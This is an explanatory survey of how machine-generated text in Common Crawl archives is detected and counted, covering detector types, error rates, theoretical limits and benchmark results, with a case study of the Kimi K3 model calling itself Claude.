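# Identifying unwatermarked machine-generated text in past web crawls, and tracing a model's dispositions to it

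## Past web crawls, unmarked text and the three questions asked of them

Developers train language models largely on pages copied from the public web. Since the end of 2022, people have published many pages that these models wrote or revised, mostly without saying so. A model trained today therefore learns partly from the output of earlier models. Researchers want to know which archived pages models wrote or revised, how common such pages are, and whether they have changed how later models behave.

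### From a web page to a training corpus

The usual starting point is Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose web archive reaches back to 2008. According to Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, it crawls publicly accessible pages about once a month and publishes a dated snapshot, known as a crawl. These snapshots probably underrepresent pages behind paywalls and logins. Each crawl is available as WARC files, which hold every page's full HTML and details of the request that fetched it, and as WET files, which hold only the text.

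A crawl needs extensive processing before a developer would train on it. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) document each step for one public corpus built from 96 crawls. They extracted the main text from the WARC files because the ready-made WET text kept too many menus and too much boilerplate. They then removed addresses on a blocklist of adult sites, kept pages that a language classifier rated as English, and used rules to filter out low-quality and repetitive text. This left about 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Next, within each crawl, they grouped documents that were at least 75% similar and kept one at random from each group, which left 20 trillion tokens. Further rules, including some against very short pages and placeholder text, reduced the corpus to 15 trillion.

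These rules may well change the share of machine-generated text, even though none of them concerns who or what wrote a page, since fluent prose easily passes a quality rule and mass-produced near-copies are removed as duplicates. CC-100, an older corpus, contains only text that a small language model trained on Wikipedia rated as predictable, a property that many detection methods treat as a sign of machine generation. The share measured in a crawl may therefore differ from the share in a corpus made from it. Outsiders can seldom check, because most developers do not release the corpora behind their models; Penedo and colleagues describe the choices that go into them as "closely guarded trade secrets".

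### Why nobody can mark the text afterwards

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Earlier models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 had already produced some web text, but few people used them. Researchers therefore treat crawls from before 2022 as controls. Nearly everything in them is human writing, so nearly every page that a detection program flags in them is a false positive. Later crawls mix human and machine writing. A crawl from 2025 can contain a page unchanged since 2009, a product description written entirely by a model, and an article that a person drafted and a model polished. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that by August 2026 about a quarter of crawlable pages contained text that a model had generated or revised.

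A developer who wants machine text to be recognisable has to act when the model generates it. The developer can add a watermark by having the generating program tilt its choice of words according to a hidden rule, which leaves a statistical trace that anyone who knows the rule can later test for. The developer can also log everything the model produces. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) points out that both methods require full control over the generating model. Neither helps with an unmarked page that somebody published in 2023. Its words are fixed, and labelling it now would require already knowing that a model wrote it. The only available evidence is the wording and whatever the archive stored about the page.

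### Two families of detector

A detector is a program that uses only a text's wording to score it for signs of machine generation. Hans and colleagues divide detectors mainly into statistical methods, most of them based on perplexity, and trained classifiers.

Perplexity is a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the logarithm of the perplexity is the average, over the whole text, of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Machine text tends to score low and human text higher. Perplexity alone is a poor guide, though, because the detector's user does not know the prompt. If someone asks a chatbot for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, the answer will contain word combinations that look very surprising to anyone who has not read the request,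 and a simple perplexity test will put it down as human. Binoculars, the detector that Hans and colleagues built, corrects for this with a second, closely related model. It computes a cross-perplexity, which measures how surprising the second model's predictions are to the first at each point in the same text, and divides one quantity by the other:

$$B = \frac{\log \text{perplexity}}{\log \text{cross-perplexity}}$$

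An odd subject raises both numbers and leaves the ratio roughly unchanged. A human writer's word choices usually differ from the first model's predictions more than the second model's predictions do, so human text gets a higher ratio. The program flags text as machine-generated if its ratio falls below a fixed threshold. A GPT-4 passage about a capybara scored 0.73, below the threshold of 0.901, so the program flagged it even though its raw perplexity was well above the average for human writing. A low ratio means only that a model similar to these two could easily have produced the text, so a person may still have written it.

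Trained classifiers learn the difference between human and machine text from labelled examples. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, describe how their company, Pangram Labs, built one. They started from a pool of about 28 million human documents, all from 2021 or earlier so that hardly any machine text would be mislabelled as human. For documents in the training set, they had language models write "mirrors", new texts that closely match the human ones in content, and they trained a neural network to tell the two apart. Most pairs were so easy that the network soon stopped improving. They then ran the partly trained classifier over the large human pool, collected the documents it wrongly flagged, generated mirrors of those, and trained again on the harder set. They avoided perplexity partly because it fails on human documents that were in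 language models' training data, such as the Declaration of Independence. This is a problem when the pages being tested come from the same crawls as the training data. Classifiers, however, can do badly on kinds of text that differ much from their training examples.

Some researchers now use general-purpose language models to detect machine-generated text. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) compares many of them with Pangram's commercial classifier.

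### Error rates and prevalence

Detectors in both families usually return a score, and the user chooses the cut-off for flagging a document. The standard measures of error are easiest to explain with a hypothetical corpus of 1,000 documents, 100 of them written by a model.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-generated | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Human-written | 45 | 855 | 900 |
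| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of documents that are machine-generated, here 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. Sensitivity is the share of machine-generated documents that the detector flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%; the ten it misses are false negatives. The false-positive rate is the share of human-written documents that it flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. Some papers instead give the specificity, which is 100% minus the false-positive rate. A stricter cut-off lowers the false-positive rate but usually lowers sensitivity too.

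A false-positive rate of 5% means that the detector flags 5% of human documents, not that 5% of its flags are wrong. In the table, 45 of the 135 flags are wrong, so the probability that a flagged document is machine-generated, called the positive predictive value, is two-thirds. It changes with prevalence even when the detector stays the same. If only ten of the 1,000 documents were machine-generated, the same detector would flag nine of those and about 50 human ones, and only about 15% of its flags would be right. Emi and Spero raise this objection against a rival product, arguing that where most text is human, a high false-positive rate means that most flagged documents are human too.

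The flagged share, 13.5%, also differs from the true prevalence of 10%. Anyone who knows both error rates can correct it by subtracting the false-positive rate from the flagged share and dividing by the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, which gives (13.5 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 10%. The calculation recovers the share exactly but does not identify which 90 of the 135 flags are correct. It also works only if the error rates, which have to be measured on other documents, hold for these.

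### Generated text and edited text

The table has two rows for authors, but not every real page fits cleanly into one of them. Machine-generated text is text whose wording a language model produced. AI-edited text is text that a person drafted and a model revised, or that the two wrote in turn. These are different targets for a detector. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports that a model leaves measurable habits of style in a text it writes whole, but does so much less regularly in a text it revises.

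Studies also differ in what they count as machine-generated. Visokay and colleagues count a page if a model generated or revised its text. Pew Research Center does much the same, counting every page that scores 0.2 or more on EditLens, an open classifier from Pangram Labs that returns a number from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully machine-generated). The paper on AI writers and editors divides EditLens scores into three zones, with human text below 0.16, edited text up to 0.63 and generated text above that. A page scoring 0.5 would therefore be included in Pew's total but classed as edited in the paper. A page scoring 0.18 would also be classed as edited in the paper, but Pew would not count it. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) classifies a book by the share of its passages that the detector flags, with "light" AI text up to 25% and "substantial" AI text above that.

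There is a case for dropping the yes-or-no label. *MixDetect* (2026) describes editing by its scope (how much of the text the model changed) and its intensity (how heavily it changed that part), and multiplies the two to get an overall magnitude. A long article with one rewritten paragraph can have the same magnitude as one lightly polished throughout, although an editor would call these very different interventions. Prevalence figures from two studies may therefore disagree simply because the studies counted different things.

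### Three separate questions

Discussions of machine text on the web often conflate three questions: whether a particular document is machine-generated, what share of a corpus is machine-generated, and whether such text gave a model a certain disposition. A disposition here means a stable tendency in behaviour, such as flattery, deception or a stated attitude to AI.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. As the invented corpus shows, a researcher can know the share precisely and still be unsure about any single page. The question about dispositions is causal, since it concerns whether the model would behave differently if its developer had left out the machine-generated documents. Even a perfect detector would not settle that, because a corpus may be full of machine-generated pages while the disposition comes from the human-written ones, or from a later stage of training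 that uses example conversations and ratings of the model's answers.

A case from July 2026 shows why someone might want the causal answer. That month the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model, Kimi K3, and users noticed that it sometimes introduced itself as Claude, the name of the models made by the American company Anthropic. Researchers in the MATS training programme tested this on a small scale and reported the result in *does distilling claude carry the persona with it*, a post on the forum LessWrong. When asked who it was, with no other instructions, K3 answered Kimi six times out of ten and Claude the other four.

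One explanation is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused Moonshot and two other Chinese laboratories of using fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of stealing American technology through distillation. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that several AI experts objected that the officials had offered no justification. A Moonshot employee also pointed out that Anthropic's newest model, Fable 5, had been public for only two weeks when K3 came out. That timing is some evidence against distillation from Fable 5, but not against distillation from the older Claude models that Anthropic had complained about in February.

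The other explanation is that K3 picked up the name from ordinary web pages where people had posted Claude's answers. In that case Moonshot did only what other developers who train on crawls also do. The four answers fit either account, and the MATS researchers say they do not prove distillation. Other experiments make the name look like even weaker evidence. *model self identification could be subliminally transferred* describes models that began to call themselves Claude after training on Claude's answers to everyday questions, even though every mention of a model or company had been removed. Apparently the models had already learned from the web which name goes with that style. According to *who do llms self identify as*, a survey of 190 models, Claude itself sometimes answers that it is Qwen or DeepSeek, two Chinese models.

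Deciding between the two accounts would require knowing which Claude-written documents were in K3's training data, whether they came from crawls or from Moonshot's own use of Claude, and what K3 would have called itself without them. Even an exact measurement of the share of machine-generated text on the web could not by itself explain why K3 was the only one of the seven models in the MATS test to give another model's name unprompted, because that share is the same for every developer who uses the same crawls.

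## Theory: what the wording of one document can prove

Statisticians treat detection as a choice between two hypotheses, that a person wrote the text or that a language model did, with the wording as the only evidence. This version leaves out AI-edited text, but it has exact answers, some of which hold for every possible detector.

### Two sources and their overlap

Suppose that human writers produce each possible text x with probability H(x), and that a model produces it with probability M(x). Nobody could estimate these probabilities for real prose, and Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, introduces them as two imaginary lotteries over all finite texts. The usual measure of how far apart the lotteries are is the total variation distance, or TV. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any one set of texts E:

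$$\mathrm{TV}(M,H)=\max_E\,|M(E)-H(E)| = 1-\sum_x \min\{M(x),H(x)\}$$

A TV of 0 means that the two sources are identical, and a TV of 1 means that no text could come from both.

A detector with a fixed cut-off divides all texts into those it flags and those it does not. Its sensitivity is M's probability for the flagged set, and its false-positive rate is H's probability for the same set, so the difference between the two rates cannot exceed TV. If half of the texts come from each source, the overall error rate is the average of the false-positive rate and the share of machine text missed. It follows that

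$$\text{lowest possible error}=\tfrac12\,(1-\mathrm{TV})$$

The rule that achieves this minimum flags every text that the model is more likely to produce than people are. Better training can bring a detector closer to that rule, but no detector can do better than it, because the wording holds no further information about its source.

Suppose machine and human texts differ only in one stock phrase, which appears in 60% of machine texts and 10% of human ones. TV is then 0.5. Flagging every text that contains the phrase gives a false-positive rate of 10% and misses 40% of the machine texts, so the average error rate is 25%, which matches the formula.

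Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned the same fact into a bound on a common summary of detector quality. A ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate as the cut-off moves. The area under it, the AUROC, is the probability that the detector gives a random machine text a more machine-like score than a random human text. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Sensitivity can never exceed the false-positive rate plus TV, and it can never exceed 1, so adding up the highest permitted sensitivity over all false-positive rates gives

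$$\mathrm{AUROC}\le \tfrac12+\mathrm{TV}-\tfrac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}$$

| TV | Lowest possible error | Highest possible AUROC | Most machine text caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40% | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 5.5% | 0.994 | 90% |

At a total variation distance (TV) of 0.5, a detector could reach a respectable AUROC of 0.875 but would still miss at least 49% of the machine text at a 1% false-positive rate. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that a plagiarism checker needs a TV of at least 0.89 to catch 90% of machine text at that rate.

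These are upper limits, and even the best possible detector may fall far below them. With the stock phrase, the only way to get a 1% false-positive rate is to flag a random tenth of the texts that contain it, which catches 6% of the machine text instead of 51%. A detector can reach 51% at that rate only if nearly all of the difference between the sources lies in texts that people almost never write. The TV between human and machine web pages therefore does not determine how much machine text a detector with a low false-positive rate could catch.

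### Several texts from one source

The theorem concerns a single observation. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that an investigator often has more than one. Their example is a Twitter account that may be a bot, where there are many posts to examine. If one source wrote all n posts independently, the right comparison is between whole collections of posts, and the distance between those approaches 1 exponentially fast:

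$$\mathrm{TV}(M^{n},H^{n})=1-e^{-nI+o(n)}$$

Here I is the Chernoff information, a positive number that depends on how the two distributions differ. When the TV for one text is δ, the number of texts needed is on the order of 1/δ².

A counting argument explains the square. Consider the share of an account's n posts that fall in the set of texts on which the two sources differ most. The expected share differs by δ between a human and a machine account, while random variation in the share shrinks as 1/√n, so the difference is detectable once √n is a few times larger than 1/δ. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on random variation, guarantees that 10/δ² posts bring both error rates below 1%, which means 40 posts if δ is 0.5 and 1,000 if δ is 0.1. In one test, Chakraborty and colleagues gave a simple classifier two texts from the same source instead of one, and its AUROC rose from 0.73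 to 0.97.

The two results are compatible because the bound still applies to the collection, but with a larger TV. *DeGenTWeb* (He, Ardi and colleagues, 2026) uses this to classify whole websites. It runs Binoculars, the perplexity-based detector, on 15 pages of each site and feeds the spread of the scores to a second, very simple classifier. With one page per site, the method wrongly labelled 0.70% of human sites as machine-written and missed 15.2% of machine-written sites. With 15 pages, these rates fell to 0.12% and 1.5%.

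A researcher judging one archived page usually cannot get this gain. Chakraborty and colleagues treat a document's sentences as separate samples, but sentences on one page share a topic and a writer. Their formula requires more samples as the dependence between them grows, and a page has a fixed number of sentences. Visokay and colleagues found that about a fifth of the usable pages in the August 2026 crawl had fewer than 150 words. On one dataset that He and colleagues cite, Binoculars missed 4% of machine texts of 256 tokens and 20% of those of 128 tokens.

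A verdict on a site also does not carry over to each of its pages, because the argument assumes a single source and many sites have changed theirs. He et al. looked at 883 machine-dominated sites from search results that had been online since before ChatGPT and had stayed active. The detector Binoculars, at its usual cut-off, flagged 5.4% of the older pages and 65.3% of the newer ones. A researcher who labelled every page by its site would put the older human pages in the wrong group. Coverage is also limited, since only 117,069 (9%) of the roughly 1.3 million sites they sampled from Common Crawl had 15 pages with enough suitable prose.

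More pages also help only if the detector's score differs between the sources. The δ in the calculation is the separation in what the detector measures, which may be much smaller than the separation in the full text. After the website company Wix overhauled its AI site builder in September 2026, He and colleagues generated 67 new sites with it. Their method recognised none of them, although it had handled the older Wix sites well. The median Binoculars score had risen from 0.86 to a human-like 0.97.

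### Whether better models must converge on human writing

Neither theorem gives TV a value. The pessimistic conclusion depends on the further premise that better models write more like people and so push TV towards zero. Sadasivan and colleagues state this as an assumption and support it with two small experiments. In one, they trained networks of increasing size on artificial sequences of three tokens, and the larger networks matched the source more closely. In the other, they compared the output of four sizes of GPT-2 with WebText, a collection of web pages. Because the distance between full texts is impossible to estimate, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and recorded only each token's group. The estimated TV fell as the models grew. However, grouping tokens can only hide differences, so the true distances may have been much larger and need not have followed the same trend.

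Ganie (2025), in *Uncertainty in Authorship*, makes the stronger claim that training itself leads to convergence. A language model learns by making human text as probable as possible, which is the same as reducing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of the gap between the human distribution and the model's. Pinsker's inequality then limits TV:

$$\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(H\,\|\,M)}$$

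If the divergence goes to zero, so does TV, and detection becomes guesswork. This is mathematically correct, but the condition is very hard to meet because the divergence adds up over every token of a document. To guarantee a TV of 0.2 or less on a page of 500 tokens, the total must be at most 0.08 (in natural-log units), or an average of 0.00016 per token. With a larger divergence, the inequality may guarantee very little. The machine text people publish also differs from what this training aims for, because chatbots are trained further to give answers people prefer, which need not be typical human ones, and a user's prompt then narrows the output to one task and style.

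*Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, objects to assuming one "monolithic" distribution of human writing. A model cannot match a schoolchild, a lawyer and a novelist with the same output. This makes complete convergence between model and human writing less likely. But a model's writing may closely resemble that of one group and differ greatly from the rest, so a detector can work well on average and badly for that group.

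Nobody can measure TV directly for real prose, but detector results give a lower bound, because TV is at least the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught about 97% of fully machine-generated documents from 24 benchmark datasets. Among 9,687 English human documents, Carbon flagged one and Pangram none. Taken at face value, these rates imply a TV of at least about 0.97 between the machine and human texts in those benchmarks. A TV that high is far from convergence, but it describes a mixture of datasets and not every kind of web page.

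The same paper contains a less obvious argument against the premise. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. If that rate holds for each of the three, any two of them are at least 0.96 apart in TV distance. By the triangle inequality, at least two of the three developers' models must then be at least 0.48 from human writing on the stories, news articles and opinion pieces in the test. For the other eight developers, the naming rate was at most 35%, so the argument shows little about their models.

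However, several reports describe detectors failing on new models. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) found that shortly after GPT-5.4 came out, Pangram 3.2 labelled 66% of the model's scientific abstracts fully human. *SnapJudge* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 labelled only 10.8% of mathematical proofs by GPT-6 Astra as machine-written or mixed. These failures are not good evidence of convergence, because a low detection rate does not put an upper limit on TV. A detector may lack the right training examples. Pangram's later version 3.3.2 did much better on the GPT-5.4 abstracts. The *SnapJudge* researchers added 1,150 passages from GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to their own detector's training data, about 1.5% of the total, and its detection rate on the Astra proofs rose from 27.4% to 64.5% at a false-positive rate of 0.005%.

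Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) ran the most direct test in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*. They took 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT, had 23 model versions released between June 2023 and August 2026 rewrite them, and trained a detector on each version's rewrites. At a 1% false-positive rate, the median detector caught 99.9% of the rewrites by its own version. Detectors trained only on a company's earlier versions caught at least 85% of a later version's rewrites in 18 of 20 cases, but they caught only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model and the newest of the 23.

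Detectors trained on the three latest OpenAI versions caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. If GPT-5 had merely moved closer to human writing, one might expect detectors trained on its successors to catch older and cruder text easily. Instead, the more two versions' word frequencies differed, the worse a detector trained on one did on the other. So new models have moved away from old models without necessarily moving towards human writing. On some measures they have done both, since Binoculars now gives several 2026 models human-like scores. But text that has converged with human writing on one property can still be easy to tell apart from it. In a test by He and colleagues on human web pages and posts from the new Wix builder, Pangram classified all 1,320 pages correctly, while no single Binoculars cut-off would have classified more than 62.5% correctly.

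A researcher working on a past crawl has an advantage over a journal editor because no model released after the crawl can have written a page in it. The list of candidate models is therefore fixed, and anyone who can still obtain their output can train a detector on all of them. There is still a trade-off between flagging human text and missing machine text. When Nakajima and Mizuno ran all 23 detectors side by side, each with a 1% false-positive rate, the errors accumulated and the set flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. One detector trained on all versions together flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

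### What a flag is worth

Positive predictive value depends on prevalence as well as on the detector's error rates. With s for sensitivity, f for the false-positive rate and π for prevalence, Bayes' rule gives the general formula:

$$\mathrm{PPV}=\frac{s\pi}{s\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

The rule is easier to use with odds. A flag multiplies the odds that a page is machine-generated by s/f, whatever the odds were before. Visokay and colleagues give realistic values of s and f for the open Pangram model, the detector they ran on all their pages. Its sensitivity to fully machine-generated English text averaged 0.725 on benchmarks outside its training data, and its false-positive rate was 4.5% on English-only pages in crawls from before 2022. A flag therefore multiplies the odds by about 16. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 33% of English-only pages in August 2026 contained generated or edited text.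 At that prevalence, a flag raises the odds from roughly 1:2 to 8:1, which gives a positive predictive value of 0.89. At a prevalence of 1%, the positive predictive value is only 0.14.

A flag is much stronger evidence when the false-positive rate is much lower. Pangram 4, the company's commercial detector, flagged 2 of 20,100 pages from the same set of old crawls, about 0.01%. If sensitivity is kept at 0.725 for comparison, one flag multiplies the odds by 7,250, and the positive predictive value is 0.99 even at 1% prevalence. Two errors are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If the pages are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval extends to about 0.036%, which would lower the predictive value to 0.95.

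An average crawl contains about 1.59 billion pages with enough text to analyse. The counts below apply the English-only error rates to all of them. Actual rates differ between languages and kinds of page, so the counts indicate only the scale.

| Prevalence | False-positive rate | Positive predictive value | Human pages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 4.5% | 0.89 | 48 million |
| 1% | 4.5% | 0.14 | 71 million |
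| 33% | 0.01% | above 0.999 | about 110,000 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.99 | about 160,000 |

Losing 110,000 human pages out of a billion may be acceptable when cleaning a training corpus. But if the claim is that a model wrote one particular page, the total matters less than whether that page might be one of those 110,000.

The detector would miss more machine pages than it would wrongly flag human ones. At 33% prevalence and a sensitivity of 0.725, it would leave about 140 million machine pages unflagged. With the 4.5% false-positive rate, about 12% of the pages that passed as human would be machine-generated. Deleting every flagged page would therefore reduce the machine text in the corpus without eliminating it, so the remainder could not serve as a machine-free comparison.

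The prevalence is also hard to choose, because a page belongs to several groups at once. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 29.5% of pages on .com domains and 5.8% on .gov domains contained machine-generated or machine-edited text in August 2026. If the open model's error rates were the same on both, a flag would be right 87% of the time on a .com page and about half the time on a .gov page. A careful analyst would use the narrowest group for which both the prevalence and the error rates are known.

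### Mathematical and practical limits

Some of these limits apply to every detector. The probability that a model wrote a page reaches 1 only if no person could have produced that wording, and Schnell calls that assumption "an audacious claim" for ordinary prose. That probability also depends on how common machine-generated text is, and total variation distance (TV) limits how well any detector can distinguish a fixed pair of sources.

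Running several detectors on one page does not raise that ceiling, since they all use the same words, but it can bring actual performance closer to it. On 1.77 million English pages from the old crawls, the open Pangram model and Binoculars both flagged 5,278, or 0.3%, almost exactly the number expected from chance overlap. On RAID, a benchmark of mostly 2023-era machine text, each caught about 72%, and the correlation between their misses implies that both caught about 58%. Requiring both flags would therefore multiply the odds that a page is machine-generated by nearly 200 instead of 16. At 1% prevalence, the positive predictive value would be about 0.66, well below what Pangram 4 achieves alone.

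The size of TV has to be measured, and the 2026 results give no reason to think that it is close to zero for whole documents in general. A detector's failure on a new model's text is not a mathematical necessity either, since new training examples have often fixed it. Price may be the most stubborn practical limit. According to *Frontier models need only one text*, Pangram 4.1 costs $376 per 1,000 documents averaging 751 words, and GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose model with similar accuracy, costs $27. At those rates, classifying an average crawl with pages of that length would cost about $600 million with Pangram 4.1 or $43 million with GPT-6.1 Sol.

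A cheap detector could make the first pass, and an accurate one could check the pages it flags. The tests by Visokay and colleagues suggest that the second pass would remove false positives. The open model flagged 1,593 of the 20,100 old pages, and Pangram 4 flagged none of those. On RAID, Pangram 4 also confirmed 96% of the machine texts that the open model had flagged. But the second pass would not recover the quarter or more of machine pages that the open model never flags, and at 33% prevalence it would still have to process more than a quarter of the crawl.

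## Benchmark tests in which the true author is known

The sensitivity and false-positive rate used in Bayes' rule usually come from benchmarks. A researcher collects text that people wrote before language models were common, has a model write comparable text, and runs detectors on both. Because the researcher knows who wrote each text, they can count every error. Whether the error rates on these two collections also hold for archived web pages depends on how the researcher assembled the collections.

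### Four detectors and the policy cap

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compares three commercial detectors, Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero, with an open classifier that OpenAI trained to recognise GPT-2. It uses 1,992 human passages from before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from old novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 192 résumés and 300 short reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart to every passage, on the same topic and of about the same length.

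For their main results, Jabarian and Imas used whichever cut-off best separated human from machine text in each genre. Pangram flagged no human-written novels, résumés or blog posts, and its highest false-positive rate was 0.75%, on restaurant reviews. It missed at most 2% of any model's texts in any genre. OriginalityAI had false-positive rates of up to 2.2% and missed up to 4.5% of a model's texts, and GPTZero's corresponding figures were 2.4% and 7%. The GPT-2 classifier flagged between 31% and 78% of human passages, depending on genre. These figures overstate the accuracy of all four detectors, because Jabarian and Imas chose the cut-offs on the same passages they then scored. Pangram's best cut-off was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels, and a researcher could not have found either value from unlabelled pages.

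They also compared the detectors under a "policy cap", which is the highest false-positive rate the user will tolerate. The user adjusts each detector's cut-off until it flags no more than that share of known human text, and then checks how much machine text it misses. Detectors can be compared at the same cap, such as 0.5%, even though a score of 0.5 means something different for each company's product. The ranges below run from the model whose texts the detector caught best to the one whose texts it caught worst.

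| Detector | False positives at a score of 0.5 | Missed at a score of 0.5 | Missed under a 0.5% cap | Missed under a 1% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% | 0.1–0.4% | 0.05–0.3% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 2.7–37% | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% | 100% | 0.2–2.9% |
| GPT-2 classifier | 95% | 0.5–1.8% | over 99% | over 99% |

GPTZero is useless when the false-positive rate is capped at 0.5% but good when the cap is 1%. This is probably because about 14 human passages (0.7%) received the same top score as most of the machine texts, so any cut-off that excluded them would also exclude those machine texts. A user who needs a very low false-positive rate therefore cannot rely on a detector's average accuracy.

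The sample of 1,992 passages is too small to test very strict caps on the false positive rate. The strictest cap that Jabarian and Imas tried, 0.01%, would allow only a fifth of a passage to be wrongly flagged. Even if a detector made no errors on the sample, its true rate could still be about 0.15%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 1.6 million human pages in an average crawl if a third of the crawl's pages were machine-generated.

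Short texts are harder to classify. Below 50 words, Pangram's false-positive rate rose to 2.5% on restaurant reviews, and GPTZero missed a fifth of the restaurant reviews written by Gemini. OriginalityAI returned an error for some of these passages because they were too short.

### RAID and its current scores

*RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger benchmark. It has about 2,000 human documents in each of eight genres, including news, recipes, poetry and Reddit posts. Eleven models each wrote a counterpart to every document from a short prompt containing its title. The researchers varied how the models chose words, then altered copies of the output in eleven ways meant to mislead detectors, producing over six million texts. The newest models, including GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, are from 2023. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) uses RAID as its main test of robustness and describes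 it as reflecting the state of the field when RAID was released in 2024.

*GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (Dugan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest scores, which come from a competition. At a 5% false-positive rate, the best entry from the Leidos team caught 99.4% of the unaltered machine texts, Pangram's caught 99.3%, and Binoculars caught 79.0%. The organisers had told the teams which generators and genres to expect and had given them training texts from all of them. The results therefore show that one detector can learn to recognise text from eleven known generators, but they are weak evidence about unknown ones. The better of two entries from a team that had not trained on RAID caught 57%.

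A 5% false-positive rate is also too high for many uses. At a prevalence of 1%, only about 17% of the flags from the best of these detectors would be correct. In *NormDetect*, Cui, Meng and Tang (2026) set a target of 0.1% and tested detectors on 600 of RAID's machine texts, most of them deliberately altered. Binoculars caught 41.3% overall and 75.5% of the roughly fifty unaltered texts. DeBERTa, a general language model they trained on labelled texts, caught 82.8% overall. However, their sample of human texts could not rule out a false-positive rate above 1% for DeBERTa in at least one genre.

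For unaltered text, the stricter cut-off misses only slightly more machine-generated text and makes a flag much stronger evidence. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) reports that Binoculars catches 80.0% of machine-generated text at a 5% false-positive rate, so a flag multiplies the odds of machine authorship by 16. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, it catches 75.5%, and a flag multiplies the odds by about 750.

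That 80.0% is almost the same as the 79.6% from 2024, as expected, since the texts and the detector are the same. It doesn't measure performance on newer models, and Binoculars now gives human-like scores to text from some of them. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 new texts by three recent frontier models in four of RAID's genres, and both detectors caught all of them. With only 200 texts, each detector's true miss rate could still be up to about 1.5%.

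### Texts that a person and a model wrote together

These benchmarks treat each text as having one author, but people also write texts with a model. In *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) gave 99 participants a text editor in which participants could ask a language model to continue their text or revise a passage. The editor logged every insertion and deletion, so the researchers could assign each token to the person, the model or both. The dataset, AITDNA, contains 362 texts, including 95 that participants wrote alone.

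Across the dataset, models supplied an average of 51% of a text's tokens, and authorship switched between person and model about 23 times per text. To score a detector that judges whole documents, someone has to turn this record into a single label. Dycke and colleagues calculate the machine's share of a document and compare it with a threshold τ:

$$a=\frac{\text{tokens written by the model}}{\text{all tokens}},\qquad \text{label}=\begin{cases}\text{machine} & \text{if } a\ge\tau\\ \text{human} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

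In the main test, τ is 0.5. A text that is 49% machine-written therefore counts as human, while one that is 51% does not, even though a reader would see little difference between them.

By this standard, Pangram wrongly flagged 15.5% of the human texts and GPTZero 11.5%. These rates cannot be compared with the near-zero rates that Jabarian and Imas found on purely human passages. The published scores imply that 148 texts counted as human, including 53 co-written texts in which the model's share was below half. Pangram flagged 23 of the 148, but Dycke and colleagues treated a verdict of "mixed" as "machine", so Pangram's verdicts on all 23 may have been correct.

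Most of the open detectors instead flagged at least 96% of the human texts, which is hardly better than flagging everything. Their scores still contained some information. One simple method, based on how highly a language model ranks each word, had an AUROC of 0.825, so a better cut-off would have helped.

Classifying each sentence separately does not solve the problem. When Dycke and colleagues tried this, the false-positive rate rose to 33.5% for Pangram and 18.1% for GPTZero. A benchmark can also use more categories. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) uses four: human text, text lightly edited sentence by sentence, text rewritten more freely as a whole, and text that a model continued from a short opening. However, these categories are based on the instructions the model received, and a model told to edit lightly may still change a great deal.

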